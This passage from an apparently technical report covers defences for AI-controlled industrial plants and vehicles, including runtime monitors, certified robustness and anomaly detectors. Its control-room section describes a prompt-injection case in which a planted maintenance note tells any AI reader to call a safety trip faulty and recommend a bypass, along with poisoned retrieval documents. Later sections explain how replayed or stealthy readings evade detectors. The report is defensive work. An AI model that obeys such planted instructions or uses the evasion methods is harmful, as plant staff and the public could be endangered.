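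Some devices cannot change at all, for example because the check is fixed in a chip. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). It also wants operators to be able to swap algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). This advice is for national security systems, but the reasoning applies to any long-lived controller.

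Before buying one, a plant should ask which signature algorithm it uses, whether staff can replace both the algorithm and the keys on site, and whether doing so would require new safety certification. Stern (2026) lists two signature schemes, LMS and XMSS, among those approved for software and firmware in US national security systems. These depend only on the fingerprint functions, but the supplier must never use a one-time key twice, because reuse makes forgery possible.

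Replacing cryptographic algorithms is still less urgent than fixing default passwords and exposed devices. Confidential data is a partial exception, because an attacker can store encrypted plant documents today and read them once the encryption can be broken. A forged signature, by contrast, is useful only while some device still accepts it.

### Language models in the control room

A language-model assistant can search manuals, summarise shift logs and answer operators' questions. An agent also uses software tools to carry out tasks. Both take in instructions and information through the same channel, as text, which is a weakness that a dosing model lacks.

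Prompt injection exploits this. At the water works, an attacker using a contractor's account might add a maintenance note with instructions for any AI that reads it to describe the trip as faulty and recommend a bypass. An operator who asks for a summary of the notes then gets the attacker's advice in the assistant's usual tone. Alarm descriptions, emails and supplier documents can contain such instructions too. Filters that look for suspicious text may catch some of them, but others can be hard to distinguish from the many instructions in real maintenance notes.

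False answers can arise without any attacker, when the model generates a plausible but incorrect valve number or limit. Tampered documents can also cause them, because many assistants retrieve passages from a document store and base their answers on them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an experiment in which five malicious documents per question caused such a system to give false answers more than 90% of the time. The manuals an assistant uses therefore need the same protection as training data, with a fixed set of approved versions that few people can change.

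The assistant's permissions determine how much harm the contractor's note can do. If the assistant can only display text, a person still has to act on it, but an agent that can write to the PLC may turn the note into a command before anyone reads it. The agent should have its own account, with access only to what its task requires, and the logs should record its actions under that account.

In December 2025, CISA and its partners advised that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. They gave this advice because they doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and because a fabricated answer could lead to unsafe conditions, damaged equipment or a production stop. They also note that the same question can produce different answers, since developers usually build in some randomness, and that the reasons for an answer are hard to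 audit.

Language models have improved considerably since then, so invented answers are now a weaker argument against them. Developers can also make the models' output less random. But when a supplier replaces the model every few months, much of the evidence that a safety function is reliable no longer applies. Better general knowledge also does not solve the problem of injected instructions. The agencies' conclusion still seems right for safety decisions, but it is not a reason to keep language models out of a plant altogether.

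The case for narrower uses is that a mistake does little harm if someone can check the answer before anything physical happens. The permissions below are suggestions for the water works.

| Use | Access | Worst result of a false or injected answer | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a passage in a manual | Approved manuals, read only | A misleading summary next to the original page | Yes |
| Summarising shift logs | Exported copies, read only | A missing or invented event | Yes, if the next shift still reads the log |
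| Drafting a new dosing limit | Exported data; can save drafts | A convincing but dangerous proposal | Only if an engineer works out the limit independently |
| Sending settings to the PLC | Write access to the pump's controller | A harmful dose within minutes | No |
| Changing or bypassing the trip | Write access to the protection | An overdose that nothing stops | Never |

Human approval is a weaker safeguard if the approver sees only the assistant's description of its proposed action, because an injected instruction can change both the action and the description. The approval screen should take the exact change and the current plant readings directly from the control system, without passing them through the language model. An AI that acts on alarms needs further limits, because even a correct alarm can lead to a dangerous action.

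## Designing the system so that a deceived AI cannot cause harm

Good tests and well-protected training data reduce the number of inputs that can deceive a model, but they cannot guarantee that none remain. Designers can also harden the model, check its inputs, and build the rest of the system so that a wrong output harms nobody. Most of the safety has to come from the rest of the system, because even hardened models fail under attack far more often than a safety function is allowed to.

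### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. For each batch of images, the training program searches for the small change *δ* that raises the current model's loss the most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. In symbols, developers look for weights that

minimise the average of max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), where the maximum is over all *δ* that change no pixel by more than *ε*

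Models trained this way make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 published models. The most robust model for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, classifies 78.8% of ordinary images correctly, and 62.1% when an attacker may change every colour value by up to 4 of its 255 steps. The best ordinary model reaches 91.0% on ordinary images, though part of that gap comes from differences in design. Compared with ordinary models of the same design, the 30 hardened ImageNet models lost an average of 8.5 percentage points on ordinary images. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, so the loss may be smaller today.

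Training a model against stronger attacks may add little protection. In one comparison on small images from ten classes, *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that such training raised accuracy under attack only from 50.7% to 51.1% and lowered accuracy without an attack from 82.1% to 78.8%.

Whether hardening a model is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen and what they lead to. Suppose an ordinary model is 8.5 percentage points more accurate than the most robust ImageNet model on ordinary images but always wrong under attack. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 12% of the images, which is hard to imagine on a public road. But an attacker chooses the moment when a mistake does the most harm, so hardening can still make sense for a vehicle when attacks are rarer, provided the rest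 of the system can cope with the extra ordinary mistakes.

### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against attacks that the developers did not try, and stronger attacks have broken many defences that once looked effective. Randomized smoothing does give a guarantee. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every colour value, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than the certified radius:

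*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here *p*_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and *p*_B is the probability that it gets the second most common. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

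The guarantee works because, when the change to the image is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap so much that the answers cannot differ greatly between them. With two classes, a change of a given size lowers the share of correct answers at worst to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − size/*σ*), which equals one half at the certified radius.

For example, suppose *σ* = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The program can only estimate *p*_A by sampling. To establish with 95% confidence that *p*_A is at least 0.99, it must get the same answer on 299 noisy copies in a row, which is a lot of computing for a single camera frame.

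A sticker is far outside this radius. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 values, and changing each by 0.5 gives a change of size 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is 37 times the certified radius. The certificate covers a change of 0.5 in at most five values, which is less than two pixels.

More noise gives a larger radius but also hides more of the image. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results with the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images the model classifies correctly with a guarantee up to that radius.

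| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Later versions remove most of the noise with a second model before classifying the image, so developers can use an ordinary pretrained classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) further improves certified accuracy by training the classifier on cases where the noise removal goes badly wrong. The radius formula stays the same, so the guarantee still doesn't cover large patches.

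### Certificates for patches

Other certificates assume a limit on the area an attacker can change, rather than on the size of the change. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied one such defence, PatchCleanser, to pictures of German traffic signs. It uses 36 square masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers any patch of the permitted size.

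The program classifies the image under each mask in turn and accepts the answer if all 36 results agree. If some results differ from the majority, it tries every second mask on the masked images that produced them. It accepts a minority answer only if that answer stays the same under every second mask. A wrong answer caused by the patch cannot pass this check, because one of the second masks hides the patch. The defence is certain to work on an image if the model classifies the clean version correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two masks.

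Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8% of the images with an ordinary model, because a mask over the middle of a sign hides the digits and makes speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training the model on masked images raised the figure to 60.0%. In a test with digital patches, the defended model read 85.7% of signs correctly, but these patches targeted the model without its defence. An attacker who knows the defence can target the 40% of images that have no certificate, so 60.0% is the safer figure to plan with.

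The certificate covers one square patch of up to 2.4% of the image. On a 75 cm wide sign that fills the image, this is a sticker up to about 12 cm across. The guarantee does not cover two stickers, a larger sticker or a complete false sign. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), the certified accuracy of one tested defence fell markedly as the patch grew. *CertMask* (2025) points out that such certificates hold even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, but it leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

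Testers calculate certificates on clean images whose correct labels they know, but a car on the road doesn't have the correct label, and the image it receives may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) therefore measures how many patched images a defence can both classify correctly and certify.

Hardening a model is still useful because it forces attackers to make larger, more conspicuous changes. But the most robust ImageNet model fails on 38% of attacked images, while even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, allows at most one failure in ten demands.

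### Checking inputs before the model uses them

Input checks are easy to add, and they catch many faults as well as careless attacks. The simplest checks set plausible limits on a reading's value and how fast it may change. Physical relations between readings allow stricter limits. At the water works, the concentration should equal the amount of chemical pumped per second divided by the flow of water. Assuming 2 grams of chemical and 1,000 litres of water per second, the concentration should be 2 milligrams per litre. If the concentration sensor shows 1.2 milligrams per litre, its reading is inconsistent with the other two.

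A second check compares readings from different kinds of sensor. How well it works depends on what the system does when the readings disagree. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving each of a vehicle's sensors, independently of the others.

| The vehicle brakes if an obstacle appears to | Chance of hiding a real obstacle | Chance of creating a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 1% | 19% |
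| Both of two sensors | 19% | 1% |
| At least two of three sensors | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With two sensors, a rule that protects against one of these attacks makes the other easier. A third sensor helps against both, but only if attackers have to deceive each sensor separately, which is not the case when all three report over one network.

Unfamiliar-input detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data and reject it if the distance exceeds a threshold. They work well for new situations, such as a kind of water the works has never received. But attackers can search for an input that raises the model's loss while keeping the distance below the threshold.

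| Check | What it catches | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility limits | Impossible values and sudden jumps | False values within the limits, or a slow drift |
| Comparison of sensors | A false reading from one sensor | Matching false readings from several sensors, or a physical decoy that all of them detect |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Inputs unlike the training data | Replayed recordings, inputs optimised to look familiar, or a trigger that was in the training data |

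Designers must also decide what happens after a check rejects an input. If the system stops, an attacker can stop it at will by sending invalid data. The system therefore needs a backup that can take over from the model and run without the rejected input.

### A safety function that does not depend on the model

The most dependable protection is a conventional safety function with its own sensors and logic, such as the trip at the water works. The trip activates when the concentration is too high, whatever the cause, so its safety case need not cover the dosing model's behaviour. This independence also avoids a wait for methods to verify the model. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that methods for verifying a new kind of controller have historically arrived years to decades after the controller.

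Even if the attacker has not tampered with the trip, it gives less protection during a long attack. The estimate of one accident in 400 years assumed an overdose every two years, so staff would usually find a broken trip in the yearly test before an overdose occurred. If a deceived model causes an overdose every day, the first one after the trip breaks will cause an accident. The trip breaks about once in 100 years, so accidents would happen at about that rate for as long as the attack continued. The plant therefore also needs a way to take control from a model that keeps triggering the trip.

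Flehmig and colleagues describe three patterns from TR 5469 for limiting what a model can do. A backup without AI can take over, a supervisor can restrict the model to a safe range of actions, or several models can vote.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

The best-developed form of backup is the Simplex architecture. It pairs a high-performance controller, here the AI, with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A runtime monitor checks the AI's inputs or outputs during operation and decides which controller is in charge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The AI proposes actions, but the monitor determines whether they reach the machine.

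It would be too late to switch when the machine is already at its limit, because the backup needs time and space to act. Engineers therefore calculate a recovery region in advance. This is the set of states from which the backup can bring the machine back to safety without crossing the limit on the way. The decision then goes as follows:

1. The monitor measures the current state and receives the AI's proposed command.
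2. It predicts the state at the end of the next control period if the machine carries out that command.
3. If the predicted state lies inside the recovery region, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If it lies outside, the monitor discards the command and puts the backup in charge. The backup can still recover, because the previous check ensured that the current state is inside the region.
5. The monitor returns control to the AI only when the state is well inside the region. Without this margin, the two controllers could alternate rapidly at the boundary.

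In this example, which uses assumed figures, a vehicle is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) towards an obstacle 20.5 metres away. Its backup can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the control period is 0.1 seconds. At speed *v*, the backup needs *v*²/(2 × 6) metres to stop, so it currently needs 18.8 metres. The AI proposes to accelerate by 2 metres per second squared. After one period, the vehicle would be moving at 15.2 metres a second and would need 19.3 metres to stop, but the obstacle would be only 19.0 metres away. The monitor therefore refuses the command and triggers the backup, which stops the vehicle 1.7 metres from the obstacle. A real system would add margins for brake delay and measurement errors.

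In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. If the region treated as safe is too large, the robot is at risk, and if it is too small, the backup takes over needlessly. They therefore calculated separate regions for different curves in the path, and the monitor combines those that apply to the stretch ahead. They also gave the robot several backup controllers, since one may be able to recover from a state that another cannot.

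The monitor kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults and when a learned controller drove it. Its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control period. Predicting one period ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the safety calculation. For more realistic motion, the researchers had to determine how much further ahead the monitor needed to predict. The safety guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the robot is modelled, and it also requires correct readings of the robot's position.

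Other monitors adjust the AI's command just enough to keep the machine safe, or blend it gradually with the backup's command. Adjusting is less abrupt than switching, but Jäger and colleagues point out that the monitor may fail to calculate a safe command in time, and that blended control is hard to verify. If the AI is deceived, an adjusting monitor may also leave the attacker in partial control and let them hold the machine close to its limit indefinitely.

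Separate computers for the AI and the backup can be too large or heavy for a small vehicle. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran both on a single chip under a hypervisor, a small program that keeps two software environments apart. One environment contains the AI and its large, vulnerable operating system, and the other has the sensors, actuators, monitor and backup. An intruder who takes over the AI's environment cannot command the motors directly. The backup also takes control when the AI's output arrives too late. A flaw in the hypervisor could still expose both environments, and the separation does not protect against false sensor readings.

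### Limited outputs and voting

A plant can also limit the changes the model can make. For example, the dosing model might be allowed to adjust a fixed table of doses by at most 20%. Designers should choose the limit on the assumption that an attacker will hold the dose at the edge of the range for weeks. If underdosing by 20% for that long would make people ill, the range is too wide. A limit in the PLC stops a deceived model but not an intruder who reprograms the PLC. A small pump restricts overdosing even then, because it cannot deliver more than its physical maximum.

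Voting protects well against independent mistakes. If each of three models is wrong 1% of the time, at least two are wrong at once in only about 0.03% of cases. Voting protects much less well against attacks, because adversarial inputs can transfer between models. Suppose an input is certain to deceive the first model and has a 50% chance of deceiving each of the other two, which is close to the average transfer rate in the original studies of hidden traffic signs. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a stop sign, the vote is then wrong in 75% of cases.

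Models that differ in design, training data and sensors should share fewer weaknesses. Nobody can calculate how many they still share, so testers have to attack the whole group at once. It is usually better to replace one of the models with a conventional measurement that does not rely on a trained model.

### Sending data only one way

Many AI applications only need to read plant data. For these, the one-way transfer that CISA and its partners recommend is sufficient. Its strictest version is a data diode, a link whose hardware can carry signals in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with only a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other. An intruder who controls the receiving computer cannot send a command back through it. The agencies also advise passing the data through an intermediate store with an audit log before it reaches the business network.

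This arrangement suits the water works' maintenance forecasts and reports, and a copy of the detector. Anyone outside the plant network who wants to act on a forecast has to telephone an operator. The dosing model cannot work behind a diode because it has to send settings to the PLC, so it must stay inside the plant network, where the output limits and the trip restrict it.

A data diode does not protect against someone who is already inside, and it transmits false readings as well as true ones. If staff leave a permanent connection in place for updates and remote support, the diode protects very little.

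### Testing whether the layers are independent

Five layers of protection can amount to only one if they all depend on the same thing. Engineers can test for this by taking each thing an attacker might control, crossing out every layer that depends on it, and seeing which layers are left. Layers most often share sensors, networks, engineering workstations and training data.

The hydrogen system on ships shows the problem with sensors, because its forecast and its shutdown rely on the same gas readings. An engineering workstation can be even worse, because it may be able to reprogram both the process controllers and the safety controllers. In the Triton attack, the intruders used such a workstation to reach the safety controllers.

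Shared training data is the least visible link between the dosing model and the detector. If both were trained on the same archive, one poisoned batch can make the dosing model underdose and the detector classify the low doses as normal.

For the water works, suppose the designers add three things:

- A low-concentration monitor with its own sensor, wired separately from the plant network, calls staff by telephone and can switch the pump to a backup.
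- The backup is a simple circuit that doses in proportion to the flow, using its own flow meter. It is less accurate than the model but stays within the safe range for all water the works normally receives.
- A valve closes whenever the pump stops or the concentration remains too low, so that customers draw treated water from the tank.

| What the attacker controls | Layers lost | What still protects customers |
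|---|---|---|
| The dosing model or its inputs | The model | Output limits, trip, low-concentration monitor and backup |
| The plant network and the PLC | The model, output limits, detector and operator screens | Trip, low-concentration monitor, backup and valve |
| The engineering workstation | The same, plus anything else that it can program | The same, if the trip, monitor, backup and valve are fixed circuits; otherwise only checks by hand |
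| The archive of training data | The model and the detector | Output limits, trip, low-concentration monitor and backup |
| The trip's sensor | The trip | The low-concentration monitor against too little chemical; against too much, only output limits and checks by hand |

As the last row shows, an attacker who can falsify the trip's sensor and command the PLC could still overdose the water. Having the second sensor also stop the pump at high concentrations would close this gap, since the attacker would then have to reach both instruments on site.

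The trip and the low-concentration monitor should both hand control to the backup, and only a person with a key should be able to return control to the model. The usual Simplex rule returns control automatically, which suits passing faults but would let an attacker start again as soon as the plant had recovered. Requiring a key also stops the opportunist from repeatedly running the pump at full speed, because the PLC no longer controls the pump after the first trip.

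Some of the most independent checks need no electronics. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to verify AI outputs with alternative sensors, including their own senses. For example, a hypothetical water treatment works that treats 10,000 cubic metres a day at 2 milligrams per litre should use 20 kilograms of chemical daily. If a technician weighs the container each morning and finds that only 14 kilograms have gone, the dose was 30% too low, whatever the screens showed. An intruder on the network cannot falsify this check, but it is too slow to be the main protection.

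The agencies also recommend setting thresholds in advance for returning to conventional automation. The water works could switch back after any trip, two rejected inputs within an hour, or a full day with the dose at its limit.

### Driving, where stopping may not be safe

The water works is an easy case because it has a tank. Even if the valve failed and dosing stopped completely, the concentration in a full, well-mixed tank holding six hours' supply would take about four hours to fall by half. A car at 130 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs six seconds and about 109 metres to stop, and it may then be standing in a tunnel or in front of a lorry.

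Simplex depends on a backup that is both simple and safe, and on a public road the two requirements conflict. Braking in the current lane is simple but can cause a collision. Pulling over to the hard shoulder is safer. However, the backup then has to find the lane markings, detect other vehicles and predict what they will do, so it needs much of the perception that the attacker may have deceived. The recovery region also changes constantly with the behaviour of other drivers, who may not act as the calculation assumes.

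The monitor has the same difficulty. In the braking example, it compares the distance to the obstacle with the distance needed to stop. If an attacker hides the obstacle from the sensor that supplies the first distance, the monitor approves every command. Nesti and colleagues used simple limits on speed and distance for a small rover, and the delivery robot has a top speed of 1.5 metres a second. Both can stop almost anywhere, so their results are weak evidence about cars on a motorway.

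One practical response is to limit the car's speed so that it can stop within the range of an independent sensor. Suppose a radar with conventional processing detects obstacles reliably up to 40 metres away, and the brakes respond after half a second and then slow the car by 6 metres per second squared. At *v* metres per second, the car needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/12 metres to stop, so it can stop within 40 metres at speeds up to about 19 metres per second, or 69 km/h. Above that speed, the car's safety depends on the AI's perception. Even with the limit, false obstacles could still make the car brake in traffic.

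Developers can also prepare several fallbacks and keep the best available one ready. On a motorway, the car could continue for a few seconds on a path it planned before the sensors began to disagree, slowing gently with its hazard lights on. That plan becomes less reliable with every second, and an attacker may have influenced it. Feng and colleagues propose measuring how often a fallback succeeds after injected faults and how long it takes. Testers should repeat those measurements with the attack still in progress, since the sticker or laser that deceived the AI will probably still be there when the fallback takes over.

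If no fallback passes such tests, the remaining option is to restrict where the vehicle operates. For a shuttle on a fixed route at 25 km/h, stopping is a safe fallback almost everywhere, and the operator can survey the few places where it is not.

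## Building an AI detector for attacks on an industrial plant

The protective layers at the water works limit the harm a deceived dosing model can do, but staff still need to detect the attack. A dose that stays 15% too low for weeks may not break any fixed limit. Anyone building a detector has to decide what it monitors, what it compares those observations with, and where it gets its data.

### What to observe

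Network-based detection monitors which devices communicate, how often and with what kinds of message. Industrial networks suit this approach because the same devices exchange much the same messages all day. It can also give an early warning, since intruders may explore a network for days before they act, as they did at the smaller Polish heat and power plant. But an attacker can send a harmful setting in an ordinary message from the usual computer. *Hide and Seek* (Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues, 2019) points out that attackers can falsify readings and commands without disturbing the normal traffic pattern.

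Process-based detection uses physical measurements and commands. It can catch an attack however the intruder got in, but only once something physical has changed, and a broken sensor can look like an attack. A third option is to monitor the controller's logic by checking whether a PLC's commands are the right response to its inputs. The three complement each other. *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning* (2024) also suggests that adding other OT data widens what a detector can find.

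### Signatures and rules

The simplest detectors compare traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, such as a sequence of bytes in a malicious message. Operators can tell from an alarm which attack was detected, and false alarms are rare. But a new attack has no signature, and neither does an intruder who logs in with a default password and sends normal commands, as the AI models mostly did in Booz Allen's test.

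Process invariants are rules that always hold in normal operation, for example that water flows when the inlet valve is open and the pump is running. Engineers can write them from the plant's design, or a program can extract them from operating records. In *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) extracted them from records of seven days of normal operation at SWaT, a small working water treatment plant that researchers in Singapore built for security tests. They converted each reading into a yes-or-no condition, such as "flow above 0.5", and searched 410,400 rows of data for rules of the form "if A and B, then C" that had no exceptions.

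They accepted rules even if the combination had occurred only once. A stricter minimum would lose rules about rarely used equipment, such as a pump that ran for only 3,164 seconds. But a rule based on a single second may reflect a coincidence and cause false alarms later, so an engineer should review the list. Yes-or-no rules are also coarse, so a flow that falls by half may still count as "flowing".

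### Physical models and the cumulative-sum rule

A physical model predicts how much a reading should change, and the residual is the difference between the measured and predicted values. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates the method on a treatment stage where a PLC turns an acid pump on when the pH rises above 7.05 and off when it falls below 6.95. In the paper's simple model, the pH falls by 0.1 per time step, starting 35 steps after the pump turns on, and rises by 0.1 per step, starting 20 steps after it turns off.

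Two tests were run on the residual, each with a false-alarm probability of 1%. One raised an alarm when a single residual was too large, and the other added up residuals over time. Both tests caught an attack that faked a high pH to keep the pump running. Only the cumulative test caught a second attack, in which the pump ignored commands to stop and reported that it was off.

The cumulative-sum rule starts at *S*₀ = 0 and updates the sum with each new residual *r*ₖ:

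*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + |*r*ₖ| − *b*), with an alarm when *S*ₖ > *τ*

The allowance *b* offsets ordinary noise, and *τ* is the alarm threshold. After an alarm, the sum restarts at zero. Suppose *b* = 0.5, *τ* = 5 and the residual stays at 1.5. The sum grows by 1 per sample, so it equals the threshold at the fifth sample and exceeds it at the sixth, which raises the alarm. A single-sample test with a limit of 2 would never raise one. The cumulative rule also raises an alarm immediately after a single residual of 5.6, but never for a constant residual of 0.4. If samples arrive every five minutes, the alarm in the example comes 25 minutes after the first wrong reading, so *b* and *τ* also determine the delay.

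*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) analyses a version that uses squared residuals. If *b* is too small, the sum will eventually reach any threshold even without an attack, so Murguia and Ruths choose *b* first and then set *τ* for the desired false-alarm rate. In the version above, *b* must be larger than the average size of the residuals when there is no attack. For bell-curve noise, that average is about 0.8 standard deviations, so *b* = 0.5 works only if the standard deviation is below about 0.63.

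Engineers can derive the model from physical laws or fit equations to recorded data. Urbina and colleagues found that models that include the control commands outperform those that only extrapolate from past readings. A detector for the pump therefore needs data on when the PLC turned the pump on.

### Learned models of normal behaviour

Writing equations for dozens of interacting sensors is laborious, so many detectors learn the relationships from recorded data. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu, 2025) distinguishes two types of model. A forecasting model predicts the next readings from earlier ones. A reconstruction model compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers, then estimates the original readings from them. The detector uses either model's error as a residual.

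Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simple form of reconstruction. If water flow, pump speed and chemical use normally rise and fall together, PCA can describe all three with one number. When the flow rises but the pump speed does not, no single number describes all three well, and the reconstruction error grows. An autoencoder is a neural network that does the same for more complicated relationships. It has to be narrow in the middle, because a network that can copy its input will reproduce an attack perfectly and detect nothing. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) warns that even a linear model could copy its input.

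Recurrent networks process the data in order and keep a summary of earlier readings, so they can detect that a valve has stayed open too long even if each reading looks normal. Transformers examine a whole stretch of time at once and learn which moments are relevant to each other. Boggia and colleagues also tested an "inverted" transformer, which learns relationships between sensors instead of between moments. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 for an ordinary transformer. The comparison used a tenth of the SWaT data because most of the models could not process all of it.

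A sensor graph represents each sensor as a point and links sensors that depend on each other. The model predicts each sensor's reading from the readings of the sensors linked to it. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review, attributes the highest published scores partly to modelling these dependencies instead of treating each sensor separately.

| Comparison with | Can catch | Tends to miss |
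|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | Familiar malicious software and messages | New attacks, misuse of normal commands |
| Process invariants | Impossible combinations of states | Wrong amounts within a permitted state |
| A physical model | Readings that do not follow from the commands | Wrong commands that the plant obeys correctly |
| Learned normal behaviour | Unusual combinations nobody wrote a rule for | Attacks that resemble the training data |

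The quantity a detector calculates also limits which attacks it can detect. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors on artificial attacks inserted into recordings from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium and from a simulated chemical plant. One detector scored how fast readings changed. On the real loop, it did no better than chance when an attack shifted readings by a constant amount, because the differences between successive samples stayed the same. It also rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor always shows some noise. PCA detected the frozen sensors almost perfectly. Two detectors that calculate different quantities are therefore more useful than two similar ones.

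Replaying old readings defeated nearly every detector in that study, because readings from a normal day match what the detectors learned as normal. A model that includes live commands might detect that the readings no longer respond to them, but in a steady plant the commands barely change. Operators could test for replay by changing the dose slightly at an unannounced time and checking that the concentration follows.

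### Recovering a controller's logic

If an intruder reprograms the PLC to run the pump too fast, the concentration rises just as a physical model predicts for that pump speed, so the residual stays small. To catch the attack, the detector needs to know what the PLC should have done. The PLC's source code would show this, but *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) reports that several state-owned operators are not allowed to share theirs with security contractors, and that some suppliers withhold it even from the operators.

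SRLR recovers the logic from recorded inputs and outputs by symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data. A recurrent network proposes formulas symbol by symbol, and the program checks how well each one predicts the PLC's commands. It then uses the error to improve the next proposals. Zhou and colleagues adapted this search to industrial controllers in four ways:

- Some controllers respond to accumulated errors or rates of change. For these, SRLR can search in the frequency domain, where integrals and derivatives become simple algebra.
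- Controllers may switch between modes. SRLR assumes that each mode lasts for a minimum number of samples, finds a formula for one mode, sets aside the data it explains and repeats the search on the rest.
- During training, it drops the data that fit worst, since these are likely to be outliers.
- It penalises complicated formulas.

In one test with added outliers, SRLR recovered weights of 0.799, 0.163 and 0.031 for the latest three readings, where the correct weights were 0.8, 0.16 and 0.032. To detect attacks, SRLR compares the PLC's real commands with those from the formula and smooths the difference, so that a brief mismatch during a mode change does not raise an alarm.

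The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attack samples a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are genuine. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | SRLR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated grid controller, false commands | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| The same, altered settings | 0.996 | 0.974 |
| The same, controller briefly disabled | 0.982 | 0.973 |
| SWaT | 0.833 | 0.760 |

On the simulated grid, an ordinary neural network performed almost as well as SRLR. At SWaT, SRLR took about four hours to learn 15 rules and found 72% of the attack samples. Eleven of the 36 attacks falsified sensors that had no fixed relationship to any actuator. Zhou and colleagues added simple range limits for these, so part of the result does not come from symbolic regression. They also used knowledge of the attacks to choose the best possible threshold for every method, and a plant would not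 have that knowledge. The gain of up to 39% that they highlight measures how accurately SRLR recovers logic from noisy data, not how well it detects attacks.

The main advantage is that engineers can read the rules. When an attacker switched off a pump, the alarm showed the formula that required the pump to be on. The method assumes that sensor readings have not been tampered with, and it does not cover controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step. It would probably also fail on the dosing model, since a neural network rarely reduces to a short formula. For that model, the works could run an approved copy on a separate computer and compare the doses. This would expose a replaced model or altered settings, but not a deceptive input, because the copy would make the same mistake.

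### Where to place the detector

Giraldo and colleagues distinguish two places to collect data: the supervisory network, which connects PLCs to the control room, and the field network, which connects PLCs to sensors and actuators. Most earlier detectors used the supervisory network, where the data comes from the PLC itself. A compromised PLC can send harmful commands to a pump while sending normal values to the control room. Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged uranium centrifuges, did this by recording 21 seconds of normal readings and replaying them throughout the attack.

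A detector on the field network reads the commands the PLC actually sends. The table summarises Giraldo and colleagues' analysis of what such a detector can find.

| What the attacker controls | Detectable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| PLC | Yes | A second controller, given the same readings, calculates a different command |
| Sensors | Yes | The readings do not fit the commands |
| Actuators | Usually | The plant does not respond as commanded |
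| PLC and actuators | Usually | Honest sensors show the effect |
| PLC and sensors | No | False readings justify the harmful commands |
| Sensors and actuators | No | False readings hide the harmful actions |

In rare cases, an attack on an actuator leaves no trace in the measured values. The two undetectable cases apply to a single control loop, so an uncompromised sensor elsewhere in the plant may still reveal the attack, for instance when water from a compromised stage reaches the next one.

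The detector at the water works should therefore take its data from the field network, not from the operator screens or the archive. Where a sensor uses an analogue wire, the detector should measure the signal on that wire. It should also receive the reading from the separately wired low-concentration monitor over a one-way link. The detector needs its own accounts, because anyone who can change its thresholds can silence it. A loss of data should also raise an alarm.

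### Learned detectors against simple ones

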